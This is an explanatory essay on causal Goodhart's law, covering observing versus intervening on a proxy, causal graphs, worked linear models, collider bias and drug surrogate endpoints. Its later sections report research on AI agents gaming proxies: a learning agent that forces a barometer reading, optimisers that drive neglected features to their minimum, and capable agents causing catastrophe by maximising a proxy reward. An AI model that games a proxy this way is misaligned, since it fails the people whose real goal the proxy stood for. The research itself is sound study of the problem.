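# Causal Goodhart: why pushing on a correlate of a goal can fail to move the goal

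## What is the difference between observing a proxy and pushing on it?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control things. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, and people now apply it to school tests, publication counts and the scores engineers use to train AI systems. In each case, someone has a goal, which is to increase a quantity that is hard to measure or hard to move. They work instead on a proxy, a measurable quantity that correlates with the goal, and expect the goal to change with it.

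In causal Goodhart, a proxy and a goal are correlated, often closely, but changing the proxy does not move the goal as the correlation suggested. This happens because the correlation came from something other than the proxy's effect on the goal.

A correlate of an outcome can be useful for predicting it but not for controlling it. A barometer is one example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1969). When the air pressure over a region drops far enough, the barometer falls, and a little later a storm arrives. The pattern may hold every time, so a sailor who sees the needle drop is right to head for harbour. But holding the needle up with a finger would not stop the storm.

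### Graphs and mechanisms

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, among others, developed a notation that makes this difference exact. It starts from a causal graph, which has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from one variable to another means, roughly, that changes in the first make a difference to the second by a route that passes through no other variable in the graph. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. A variable's direct causes are called its parents.

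Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which its parents and any influences left out of the graph determine its value or its probabilities. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level if someone has pressed the igniter, and zero otherwise. How well the meat cooks equals the flame if there is meat on the grill, and zero otherwise. The flame is an intermediate variable, meaning one on the causal path between two others, because the gas cooks the meat only through the flame. A common cause instead has arrows to two variables, which need not have an arrow between them. If M is the proxy, G the goal and Z a common cause, the barometer graph is M ← Z → G, with air pressure as Z.

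Pearl's important assumption is that the mechanisms are separate, so someone can disrupt one without changing the others. Suppose the gas is on high, and someone overrides the burner by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it, which gives a low flame. The meat comes out rare, but the gas stays on high because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. To model this, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leave the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrow out of it.

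### Seeing and doing

The harbour-bound sailor relies on an ordinary conditional probability, P(G = g | M = m), which is the probability that the goal has the value g given that the proxy was observed at m. Pearl added the notation P(G = g | do(M = m)) for the probability that the goal has the value g if somebody sets the proxy to m from outside. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention.

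An observed value of M is evidence about whatever caused it, and so about that cause's other effects, but a forced value is evidence only of the forcing. This is why an intervention removes the arrows into M. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that people run more in some seasons than in others. Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who has just switched it on can infer neither. The pavement gets wet in both cases because the arrow from sprinkler to pavement remains.

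The algebra is short. In a causal graph the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each mechanism, the probability of each variable given its parents. For the barometer graph that is

P(z, m, g) = P(z) · P(m | z) · P(g | z)

An intervention on M replaces the mechanism of M, so its factor drops out. The result is the truncated factorisation:

P(z, g | do(M = m)) = P(z) · P(g | z)

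Adding up over the possible values of Z gives the probability of the goal after the push, which one can set beside the probability after merely looking:

Seeing: P(g | M = m) = Σ_z P(g | z) · P(z | M = m)

Doing: P(g | do(M = m)) = Σ_z P(g | z) · P(z) = P(g)

Both lines use the same mechanism for the goal, P(g | z), but they weight the values of Z differently. A low reading is evidence of low pressure, so the observer should give low pressure more weight. Forcing the needle down doesn't change the probability of low pressure, so the chance of a storm stays at its ordinary rate. If there were also an arrow from M to G, the last factor would be P(g | z, m), which still depends on m after the truncation, and the push would generally have some effect.

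The encyclopedia's entry on causal models also gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot feel it. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine. On other days both chances are 10%. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. She eats one on 26% of all days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and on about 69% of those days she is deficient. The chance of a migraine is therefore about 0.65 on days with a banana and 0.12 on days without, a more than fivefold difference that would show up in a diary of her days. If she instead made a rule of eating a banana every day, or of never eating one, the deficiency would still come on 20% of days, and the chance of a migraine would be 0.26 under either rule. Giving up bananas to prevent migraines would be an example of causal Goodhart.

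The example comes from a dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Let a banana be worth 1 to Cheryl and a migraine −20. Evidential decision theory, in its simplest form, scores an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. That gives about −12 for eating the banana and −2.4 for abstaining, so the theory recommends abstaining. Causal decision theory treats the act as an intervention and gives −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so it recommends eating the banana. A decent reply on behalf of the evidential theory is that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she should no longer believe that the arrow from deficiency to banana describes her choice, so observing and intervening lead her to the same expectations. That may well rescue the theory, but it helps less when someone has taken the 0.65 from a record of days on which nobody was intervening. People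 who pick a proxy from past data are usually in that position.

Pushing on a proxy can fail to move the goal even when the two are perfectly correlated. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026), a paper that checks such results by machine, includes an example where two variables both copy a yes-or-no common cause, which is "yes" with probability p. Observing "yes" on one variable makes "yes" on the other certain, but setting the first to "yes" leaves the other's probability of "yes" at p. If p is 0.01, for instance, that probability stays at 1%.

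Data showing that a proxy correlates with a goal cannot, by themselves, show that pushing on the proxy will move the goal. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) states that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal model that generates a probability distribution, and that one cannot in general recover this effect from the distribution alone. For example, a proxy M, a goal G and a third variable X could be related in three ways: M → X → G, M ← X → G, or M ← X ← G. All three graphs imply that M and G are correlated and that the correlation vanishes among cases with the same X, but pushing on M moves G only in M → X → G. Extra assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can sometimes distinguish the graphs, but those assumptions have to come from something other than the correlations.

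Not every deliberate push counts as an intervention in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who freely sets a barometer dial by hand, but looks up the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. The dial still correlates with storms, though it doesn't cause them. In another case, a drug has no effect of its own, but being given it makes patients expect to recover, and more of them do. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock rule out such cases with four conditions. The push must be the only thing that fixes M. It must not affect G by a route that bypasses M, and it must not itself result from something that affects G by such a route. It must also leave G's other causes unchanged. Deciding by coin flip who gets the drug keeps the choice from depending on other causes of recovery, as the dial setting depended on air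 pressure. It doesn't remove the placebo effect, which is one reason trials give the other group a dummy pill.

### Garrabrant's causal type

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, published at the end of 2017 by Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this distinction to Goodhart's law. It separates at least four ways a proxy can break. In the causal one, proxy and goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal, so "intervening on the proxy may fail to intervene on the goal". The correlation may exist because the goal causes the proxy, or because something else causes both. Either way, someone who raises the proxy by a means that does not involve the goal will fail to raise the goal. But someone who could push the barometer up by raising the air pressure over the whole region would get the fine weather too. Garrabrant's own example is someone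 who wants to be taller, notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and starts practising basketball.

The other three types work differently, though Garrabrant also illustrates them with height and basketball, this time with skill as the goal. Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy is imperfect, so picking the highest score also picks for luck and noise. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best man in the league, who stood 6′3″. Extremal Goodhart happens where very high values of the proxy come from unusual conditions. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

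Garrabrant distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other types by whether the problem goes away when one samples cases in which the proxy is already high, instead of making the proxy high. Selection means choosing among existing cases by their proxy value without changing them. Someone who selects is conditioning on the proxy M, so P(G | M = m), which the correlation describes, is the right distribution for predicting the goal G. Someone who intervenes on M needs P(G | do(M = m)), which may be different.

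Suppose a basketball coach wants a stronger team and has noticed that taller players are better. If she hires tall players, they bring long arms, a long stride, and whatever else goes with being tall among basketball players, and the team improves by roughly as much as she would expect from past records. If she instead puts her current players in high heels, their measured height rises by the same amount, but their arms don't grow, they run more slowly, and some of them hurt their feet.

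Height helps directly in basketball, so the few inches that heels add might be worth something even though they are bad shoes to play in. But heels also harm the team in ways unrelated to height, which breaks one of Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions. A clean intervention on the *recorded* height would be to write larger numbers on the team sheet, which would leave the team exactly as good as before. Real-life pushes on a proxy tend to have side effects, as the heels do, so the goal can end up lower than it started.

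Selection does not prevent the other three types. The coach who hires by height still gets players who fall short of the best, still has reason to be wary of a candidate like Wadlow, and will meet applicants in thick soles once they learn how she chooses. She can also choose only from players who exist and are willing to sign. Garrabrant concedes that selection is not always possible, but gives an example where it is. Someone who wants an algorithm that performs well on random inputs can choose among algorithms by their scores on some test inputs. Choosing an algorithm doesn't change how well it performs, so causal Goodhart cannot arise. About three months later, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) widened the causal type to cover any case in which the regulator's own action changes the relation between measure and goal.

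In 2017, Garrabrant thought the causal type had little to do with AI. He could not come up with a good AI example, he explained, because most AI did not act in the kind of environment where the problem arises, and where it did, the errors were easy to avoid. His point about environments holds for a program that sorts or scores things without changing them, since that is selection, but not for a system that takes actions, because such a system can raise a proxy itself. Whether that system would easily avoid the error depends on whether it has learned which variables are causes.

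## When does pushing on a correlate move the goal?

A proxy and a goal can correlate under several causal structures, and the structure determines how far the goal moves when someone pushes on the proxy. The small models below use made-up numbers to show how large the differences can be. In each model, every variable averages 0, every relation is linear, and every variable has its own independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. A variable with no causes in the model equals its noise.

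For each model there are two things to work out at M = 2. One is the goal an observer should expect in a case where M happens to be 2. The other is the average goal after a push, do(M = 2). The observer's best forecast is

E[G | M = m] = (Cov(M, G) / Var(M)) · m

Here Var(M) is the variance of M, and the covariance Cov(M, G) measures how much M and G vary together. Cov(M, G)/Var(M) is the slope of the line fitted to a scatter plot of G against M in past cases. To calculate the result of the push, we replace the equation for M with M = 2 and average G.

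### Causes, effects and common causes

In the barometer example, Z affects both M and G, and neither affects the other, so M = Z + noise and G = Z + noise. Z and the noise in M each have variance 1, so M has variance 2. M and G share only Z, so their covariance is 1. The slope for predicting G from M is therefore ½, and the forecast for G at M = 2 is 1. This is because, on average, half of a reading of 2 comes from Z and half from noise, and only Z affects G. The equation for G doesn't contain M, so G still averages 0 after do(M = 2).

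Next, let the proxy M be an effect of the goal G, as a test score is an effect of what a pupil knows, so M = G + noise. The variance of M is again 2, its covariance with G is 1 and the forecast is 1. If a teacher changes the grades, as in an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, the result is 0, because changing a grade doesn't change what the pupil knows.

Selecting cases by their scores is different from changing the scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model optimisation as keeping only the cases with M above a threshold m, and then raising the threshold. For a bell-curve goal that varies more than the noise, they prove that the average goal among the remaining cases keeps rising in proportion to m. If the goal has variance 2 and the noise variance 1, that average approaches two-thirds of m. The average rises even though the correlation between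 M and G among those cases shrinks towards zero. Thin tails matter to this result. In another of their examples, where the error can be enormous and tends to be large when the goal is small, the average goal falls to zero as the threshold rises.

When the proxy causes the goal, with G = 0.5M + noise, the variance of M is 1 and its covariance with G is 0.5, so the fitted line has a slope of ½ and predicts G = 1 at M = 2. Setting M to 2 also gives an expected G of 1. The fitted line has the same slope in all three models, but only in this one does it correctly predict the effect of setting M.

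Many real proxies probably do some good and also share a cause with the goal. Let M = Z + noise and G = 0.3M + Z + noise. For cases like this, Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, recommends a method that the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1921 for reading a covariance off the graph. One lists the paths between M and G, leaving out any path on which two arrowheads meet. For each path one multiplies the coefficients along it, then multiplies by the variance of the variable from which the path's arrows set out, and finally adds the paths together:

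M → G: 0.3 × Var(M) = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

M ← Z → G: 1 × 1 × Var(Z) = 1

The covariance is 1.6. Dividing by the variance of M gives a slope of 0.8, of which 0.3 is the effect of M and 0.5 comes through Z. If we observe M = 2, we should expect a goal of 1.6, but if we set M to 2, we should expect only 0.6. Checking whether the goal rises after the push would not expose the mistake, because it does rise, though by well under half of the amount predicted from past data.

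*Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) presents four simulated data sets for teaching this point. Each has an exposure X, an outcome Y and a third measured variable, and each comes from a different causal mechanism. In all four, the scatter plots look alike, the fitted line has a slope of 1, and X correlates with the third variable at 0.7. Raising X by one unit raises Y by only 0.5 in the data set where the third variable is a common cause of X and Y, but by 1 in the other three.

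### A positive correlation that hides damage

Suppose firms with high demand work a lot of overtime and make a lot of money, although the overtime itself tires people and slightly reduces profit. Let Z be demand, M overtime and G profit, with M = Z + noise and G = −0.2M + Z + noise, where Z and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Overtime has variance 2, so the direct path from M to G contributes −0.2 × 2 = −0.4 to their covariance. The path through Z contributes 1, so the covariance is 0.6 and the slope of G on M is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. A firm observed with overtime of 2 therefore has an expected profit of 0.6. If a manager orders overtime of 2, expected profit is −0.4, because the order doesn't change demand.

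The slope has the wrong sign whenever the proxy lowers the goal and Z's contribution to the slope is positive and larger in size. Pearl connects this with Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses when we compare only cases with the same value of a third variable. Among firms with the same demand, the slope of profit on overtime is −0.2, which is the effect of overtime.

### Correlations that come from the sample

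M and G can also correlate when neither affects the other and they have no common cause, if both affect which cases get into the data. This differs from choosing cases by their proxy value, because here the goal also affects which cases get in. Suppose merchants price wine at random, so price M and quality G are unrelated in the market as a whole. One shop stocks only bottles whose price seems to its buyer to match their quality, and the buyer makes errors in tasting. In the model, the shop stocks a bottle only if M − G + noise = 0.

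On a shelf like that, more expensive wine tends to be better. If a bottle has a price of 2, its quality and the buyer's error must add up to 2. Quality and error vary equally, so the expected quality is half of that, or 1. But putting a price sticker of 2 on every bottle in the shop leaves the average quality at 0. If the buyer then applied the rule again, it would remove most of the stock and leave bottles with an average quality of 1, which would look like a success even though no wine had improved.

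Pearl's general formula is that when M and G are unrelated in the whole population, the slope inside the sample is −bc / (1 − b²), where b and c are the effects of M and G on inclusion, measured in standard units. In the wine shop b is about 0.58 and c is about −0.58, so the slope is 0.5. If M and G both make inclusion more likely, the slope is negative.

Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a variable on which two arrows meet, like inclusion in the sample here. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* examines a report that smokers were less likely to catch the virus. It assumes that smoking has no effect on infection and shows that selective sampling alone can produce a large association of that kind. Such an association therefore doesn't establish that taking up smoking would reduce the risk of infection. *Relationship between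 collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* describes another suspected case, the "obesity paradox", in which obesity often appears to go with lower mortality among people who already have a chronic disease, though it goes with higher mortality in the population overall.

People can enter a dataset selectively by volunteering for a study and leave it selectively by dropping out. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that this can distort estimates of association, although researchers often expect it to distort only estimates of how common something is. According to Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, a correlation created by such selection reflects no causal relation in any population, including the people in the sample.

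### One path among several

A proxy can cause the goal and also be correlated with it through other paths. Let Z cause both M and a second variable W, each with its own noise, so that M has variance 2 and covariance 1 with W. Let G = 0.5M + 0.5W + noise. The path M → G contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the covariance of M and G, and the path M ← Z → W → G contributes 0.5. The slope is therefore 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the forecast for G at M = 2 is 1.5. Setting M to 2 gives an expected G of only 1, because the forecast relies on high M usually coming with high W in the data, and setting M doesn't change W.

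| Arrangement | Equations | Correlation of M and G | Expected G on seeing M = 2 | Average G after do(M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | M = Z + noise; G = Z + noise | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| M an effect of G | M = G + noise | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| M a cause of G | G = 0.5M + noise | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Cause plus common cause | M = Z + noise; G = 0.3M + Z + noise | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Harmful cause plus common cause | M = Z + noise; G = −0.2M + Z + noise | 0.33 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
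| One of two paths | M = Z + noise; W = Z + noise; G = 0.5M + 0.5W + noise | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selection into the sample | M and G unrelated; sample has only cases with M − G + noise = 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The last column applies only to pushes without side effects like those of the high heels. If someone raises M to 2 in the two-path model with a method that also lowers G directly by 1.5, G ends up at −0.5, even though raising M still pushes G up.

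Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, think side effects of this kind are the most important reason why laboratory measures mislead in drug trials. They cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering diets, hormones and drugs. Cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. A trial of one drug, simvastatin, reported a 25% fall in cholesterol and a 30% fall in deaths from all causes. So changing the same proxy by different methods can lead to very different results. Fleming and DeMets also describe the opposite error, in which a treatment helps by a path that bypasses the proxy, so anyone watching only the proxy would discard it.

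### Why a higher correlation does not help

A proxy with a correlation of 0.95 can be a worse lever than one with 0.4. In the table, the proxy with the highest correlation has no effect on the goal. More generally, the correlation can grow while the causal effect stays at zero. In the common-cause model, multiplying both noise terms by a number s changes the correlation to 1 / (1 + s²) and the forecast at M = 2 to 2 / (1 + s²), so both increase as s shrinks.

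With s = 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the forecast is 1. With s = 0.5, they are 0.8 and 1.6, and with s = 0.1, they are 0.99 and 1.98. The average goal after do(M = 2) is 0 in every case, so the better the proxy is as a predictor, the more the forecast overestimates the result.

Likewise, a weak correlation is poor evidence that pushing on M won't move the goal. If the noise in G is multiplied by 10 in the model where M causes G, the correlation drops from 0.45 to 0.05, which a small study could easily miss, but do(M = 2) still raises the average goal by 1. If the effect of M in the overtime model is −0.5 instead of −0.2, the two paths cancel and the correlation is exactly 0, but setting M to 2 lowers the average goal by 1.

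Some systems produce nearly exact cancellation all the time. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that, like a thermostat, adjusts its output to hold one variable steady against outside disturbances. In heating terms, the room temperature is the heater's output plus the influence of the weather. The output correlated at −0.999 with the weather, which it does not affect, and at 0.002 with the room temperature, which it affects directly. If someone disconnected the thermostat and forced the output up by one unit, the temperature would also rise by one unit. The correlation with temperature is close to zero because the controller keeps the temperature nearly constant.

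*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a treatment can improve a marker yet worsen the outcome, even when the two are perfectly correlated among treated patients and among untreated patients. Suppose higher numbers are worse, and the outcome equals the marker in untreated patients but twice the marker in treated patients. A treatment that lowers the average marker from 10 to 6 then raises the average outcome from 10 to 12.

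A treatment can in ordinary ways change the relationship between a marker and the outcome it predicts. Suppose 30 people in 100 have growths in the bowel, and 6 of the 30 have the dangerous kind, which becomes cancer in half of cases. A drug that clears up 10 of the harmless cases cuts the number of people with growths by a third, but 3 people still get cancer. The rate of cancer among people with growths has risen from 10% to 15%, so the marker no longer predicts cancer as it did when doctors studied it. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a discussion of cancer trials, reports that the candidate markers it examines usually pass tests that compare patients with one another, but less often pass tests that compare the effects of treatments.

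A strong correlation is good evidence that some explanation exists, but it doesn't help much in deciding which row of the table applies.

### Pushing on the common cause

If M and G share a common cause Z that someone can change, pushing on Z may work better than pushing on M. In the pure common-cause model, setting Z to 2 for every case gives M = 2 + noise and G = 2 + noise, so both average 2 and the goal has moved by the full amount. But Z no longer varies, and it was the only source of the correlation between M and G. That correlation falls from 0.5 to 0, so a case with M = 4 now has the same expected goal as a case with M = 0.

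Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a form of causal Goodhart, even though the goal has improved. Their example is two school tests whose scores correlate. A teacher who trains every pupil in taking tests removes one reason pupils did well or badly on both, so a score on one test becomes a weaker guide to the other. The training may have been worthwhile, but it causes problems if the school keeps choosing pupils or methods by the less informative score.

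In the mixed models, fixing Z leaves only the proxy's own effect in its relationship with the goal. With G = 0.3M + Z + noise, setting Z to 2 raises the average goal to 2.6 but lowers the correlation between M and G from 0.68 to 0.29. In the overtime model, average profit rises to 1.6 and the slope of profit on overtime changes from 0.3 to −0.2, so an investor who still picked firms with more overtime would now tend to pick slightly less profitable ones.

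Some causes of a proxy are not worth pushing on. If the goal G affects the proxy M only through an intermediate variable X (G → X → M), then setting X to raise M leaves G unchanged and cuts the link between G and M.

Fixing Z at one value for every case is extreme. A gentler push would raise Z by 2 for every case and leave the differences between cases unchanged. The correlation between M and G would stay at 0.5, and M would rank cases as well as before, but the line fitted to the original data would now underestimate G. M would average 2, for which the line predicts a G of 1, while G would actually average 2. Someone who tracked progress with that line would conclude that the push had worked half as well as it did.

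## How have researchers modelled proxy failure causally?

Intervening on a common cause of the proxy and the goal can raise the goal even though the line people had fitted to predict it from the proxy stops being accurate. Published models of Goodhart's law differ on whether this counts as failure, because some define failure by what happens to the goal and others by what happens to the correlation. Several do not include an intervention.

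### Manheim and Garrabrant's three interventions

Manheim and Garrabrant use "regulator" to mean anyone trying to improve a system by means of a metric. Each possible state of the system has a goal value and a metric value. The regulator can use only the metric, so they set a threshold and permit only the states that score above it. This selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart requires a regulator who changes the system, and the paper distinguishes three cases by which variable the regulator sets.

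In a shared-cause intervention, the regulator sets a variable X that causes both goal and metric, as when the teacher trains every pupil in taking tests. In an intermediary intervention, X lies on the path from goal to metric (G → X → M), and setting it makes goal and metric independent. The paper gives no example, but a teacher filling in the answers on pupils' exams would be one, since the marks would then depend on the teacher's answers rather than the pupils' knowledge. In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric itself, as when the teacher changes the marks.

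The paper's windmill example fits these diagrams less well. A planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but building many in one area slows the wind there and makes the model inaccurate. Since wind affects both the survey readings and the electricity produced, this is closest to a shared-cause intervention, except that the planner changes the shared cause by accident and in the wrong direction. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen without uncertainty or mistaken beliefs about the original relationships.

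A mistaken belief about the graph does not make a failure causal in their scheme either. Suppose the regulator thinks the metric and the goal are directly linked when they only share a cause. If the regulator only selects cases by the metric, the regressional or extremal error may be worse than expected, but the failure is not causal Goodhart. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* repeats this point.

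A regulator can also reward other people for changing a metric instead of changing it directly. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant model the reward as adding the regulator's metric to the agent's own goals. The agent then finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked, or that had never varied before, and changes it. They describe this as metric manipulation but classify it as adversarial Goodhart because an agent makes the change. The same graph can therefore fall into two of their four categories, depending on who makes the change.

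### One name for two failures

Under Garrabrant's 2017 definition, causal Goodhart occurs when pushing on the proxy fails to move the goal. Under the 2018 definition, it occurs when the regulator's action causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. The two failures often happen together, but either can happen alone.

| Push | Does the goal move? | Does the metric still tell cases apart? |
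|---|---|---|
| Set a shared cause to one high value | Yes | Less well, or not at all |
| Set an intermediary between goal and metric | No | No |
| Give every pupil the same mark | No | No |
| Add ten marks to every pupil's score | No | As well as before |

Adding ten marks to every pupil's score is a clear case of what Garrabrant described in 2017, because nobody has learned anything. But the pupils keep their order, and the correlation between marks and knowledge doesn't change. A mark of 60 now indicates less knowledge than it did, so a defender of the 2018 definition could say that the relationship has changed. But it is odd to call this a collapse, and anyone who knows about the ten marks can subtract them.

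Setting the shared cause does the reverse, improving the goal but making the metric worse. The 2018 paper warns that extreme interventions may work less well than moderate ones. This warning makes sense for someone who keeps relying on that metric, but not for someone holding up a barometer needle, because pushing the needle is useless at any strength.

Later descriptions of the 2018 paper tend to use Garrabrant's 2017 definition. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the article, repeats his wording. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also presents the paper's causal category as a non-causal relationship in which intervening on one variable may not affect the other. Neither summary would lead a reader to expect shared-cause intervention on the paper's list. Garrabrant's version is the relevant one for deciding what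 to push on, but the collapse of the relationship between proxy and goal matters to anyone who has to keep measuring.

### Parents, children and siblings

Mateusz's *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness* extends an earlier diagram that sorts proxies by their causal relation to the goal. A parent proxy causes the goal, as money contributes to happiness. A child proxy is an effect of the goal, as the result of a test for a few common contaminants is an effect of water quality. A sibling proxy shares a cause with the goal. For example, results on a hiring test and good work on the job both depend on skill. A disconnected proxy has no causal link to the goal, as with the number of pirates in the world and global temperature, which have moved in opposite directions over the last 200 years.

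Only a push on a parent can move the goal. The disconnected class covers a case that causal graphs tend to leave out, where the proxy and the goal correlate by accident. Two trends can coincide, and someone who searches through enough variables will find some that correlate with any goal. Pushing on such a proxy won't move the goal, and the proxy may not predict the goal well either, because nothing keeps the two variables together.

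The scheme is too coarse for mixed cases. If overtime rises with demand and slightly lowers profit, it is both a sibling and a parent of profit, and neither label gives the sign or size of its effect. Pushing on a parent can also fail. Money is a cause of happiness, but someone who keeps chasing it at the expense of free time and friendships may end up less happy.

*Constructing Goodhart* uses a graph to describe a similar failure in the story of the Soviet nail factories. In the story, the factories were judged by the number of nails they made, so they produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The economic value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number is a cause of value, but the factory raises it by making the nails smaller and weaker.

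In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a formal version of this problem that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020. In their model, the world has several features, and raising any of them uses up part of a limited budget. The proxy counts only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an optimiser maximises the proxy and settles in one state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value.

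In Neth's example, the goal is x + y and the proxy is x. Neither feature can go below 0, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. An optimiser that maximises x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, so the goal ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if it starts from x = 3 and y = 3, where the goal is 6, but a small gain if it starts from x = 2 and y = 2, where the goal is 4. Neth uses this to argue that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main condition for harm is too weak, since the lower limit on y can prevent the loss.

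This model uses a cost function instead of a causal graph. Neth shows that it can also cover a correlated proxy, where one cares only about x but maximises y because the two usually go together. The theorem then implies that x falls to its minimum, because y uses up the budget. The barometer case is different, because holding up the needle leaves the weather unchanged.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models an agent that acts on the world to maximise a proxy reward, but focuses on how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe and does worse than it would with a policy chosen without any such information. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with only a modest number of bits lets it improve on the present level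 of true reward. The result depends on the amount of information, so it doesn't distinguish a proxy that rewards a cause of the goal from an equally informative one that rewards a symptom.

### Separating the lever from the measure

Using separate nodes for the variable one pushes on and the variable one reads removes much of the confusion between the two failures. Mateusz's diagram does this, with one arrow from intervention to target and another from target to measure. If the first arrow is missing, the intervention does not move the target. If the second is missing or has changed, the measure no longer reflects what happened to the target.

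Mateusz sorts mistakes by what the agent got wrong about the causal diagram. In a structural error, a variable or arrow is wrong or missing. Causal Goodhart is an error of this kind, for instance when the intervention is not upstream of the target. In a functional error, the arrows are right but the agent has the wrong rule for how one variable affects another. The third class is mistakes about the random influences. These may be harmless if the randomness just adds to the target, because the best intervention stays the same.

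On this account, every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding the causal relationships, which seems to contradict Manheim and Garrabrant's claim about the windmills. The disagreement is mostly about what the planner's diagram should contain. The planner may have been right about how wind speed affects electricity, but left out the arrow from the mills to the wind. Mateusz discusses such cases, in which an intervention appears to break the diagram, and argues that strictly speaking it can't, because the diagram was already incomplete.

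Mateusz also has a narrower definition of failure. The target must fall short of expectations, and the agent, on learning this, must see that a different intervention would have been better. Suppose a manager raises a proxy and the target improves by less than half as much as past data suggested. If no other available action would have improved it more, this isn't a Goodhart failure under Mateusz's definition, although the correlation was badly misleading. The definition is reasonable for judging decisions, but it leaves out errors that matter for judging forecasts.

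Selection is harder to express in this framework. Mateusz represents regressional Goodhart as an extra arrow that bypasses the target and runs from the intervention straight to the measure. But a coach who picks the highest scorers from a trial will pick some who were lucky, without having done anything to change their scores.

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton builds a graph that includes an action and runs learning programs on it. A dog wants to wear its coat in the rain and leave it off in the sun. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the next period's weather, and the dog can see the barometer but not the pressure. It can wait, go out with or without the coat, or press a button that sets the barometer to high. The model has one factor for each variable, as in the truncated factorisation, and the barometer's factor is P(B | pressure, last action).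 After a press, this factor no longer depends on the pressure.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. DQN learns the value of actions from a stored pool of past experience. In all ten runs, it learned to press the button when the barometer was low, then go out without a coat after a high reading. A2C learns only from experience gathered under its current strategy, and in all ten runs it learned to wait for a natural high reading. A2C's average reward was 4.15, against 2.05 for DQN. Ashton suspects that DQN's stored experience mixed natural high readings with forced ones because it didn't record whether the dog had just pressed the button. Ashton acknowledges that including past actions in what the program sees might remove the problem. The toy example therefore shows that the error is possible, but not how common it is.

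### Models that raise a threshold

Other work doesn't use graphs. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy. Like Majka and El-Mhamdi, they model optimisation as increasingly strict selection by the metric. The effect on the goal depends on how often very large discrepancies occur.

If the goal and the discrepancy between proxy and goal both follow bell curves, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases fades very slowly as selection on the proxy gets stricter. If instead the goal is bounded and extreme discrepancies are much more common, as under a power law, the average goal rises at first and later falls back to its level without selection. By one estimate, stricter selection can then become counterproductive surprisingly early. With a correlation of 0.9, it may be unwise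 to keep fewer than the top 49%, and with 0.99, fewer than the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and find a case where thinner tails in the discrepancy make the goal fall faster. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the threshold approach to general-purpose AI and treats the training objective as at best a proxy for the true goal.

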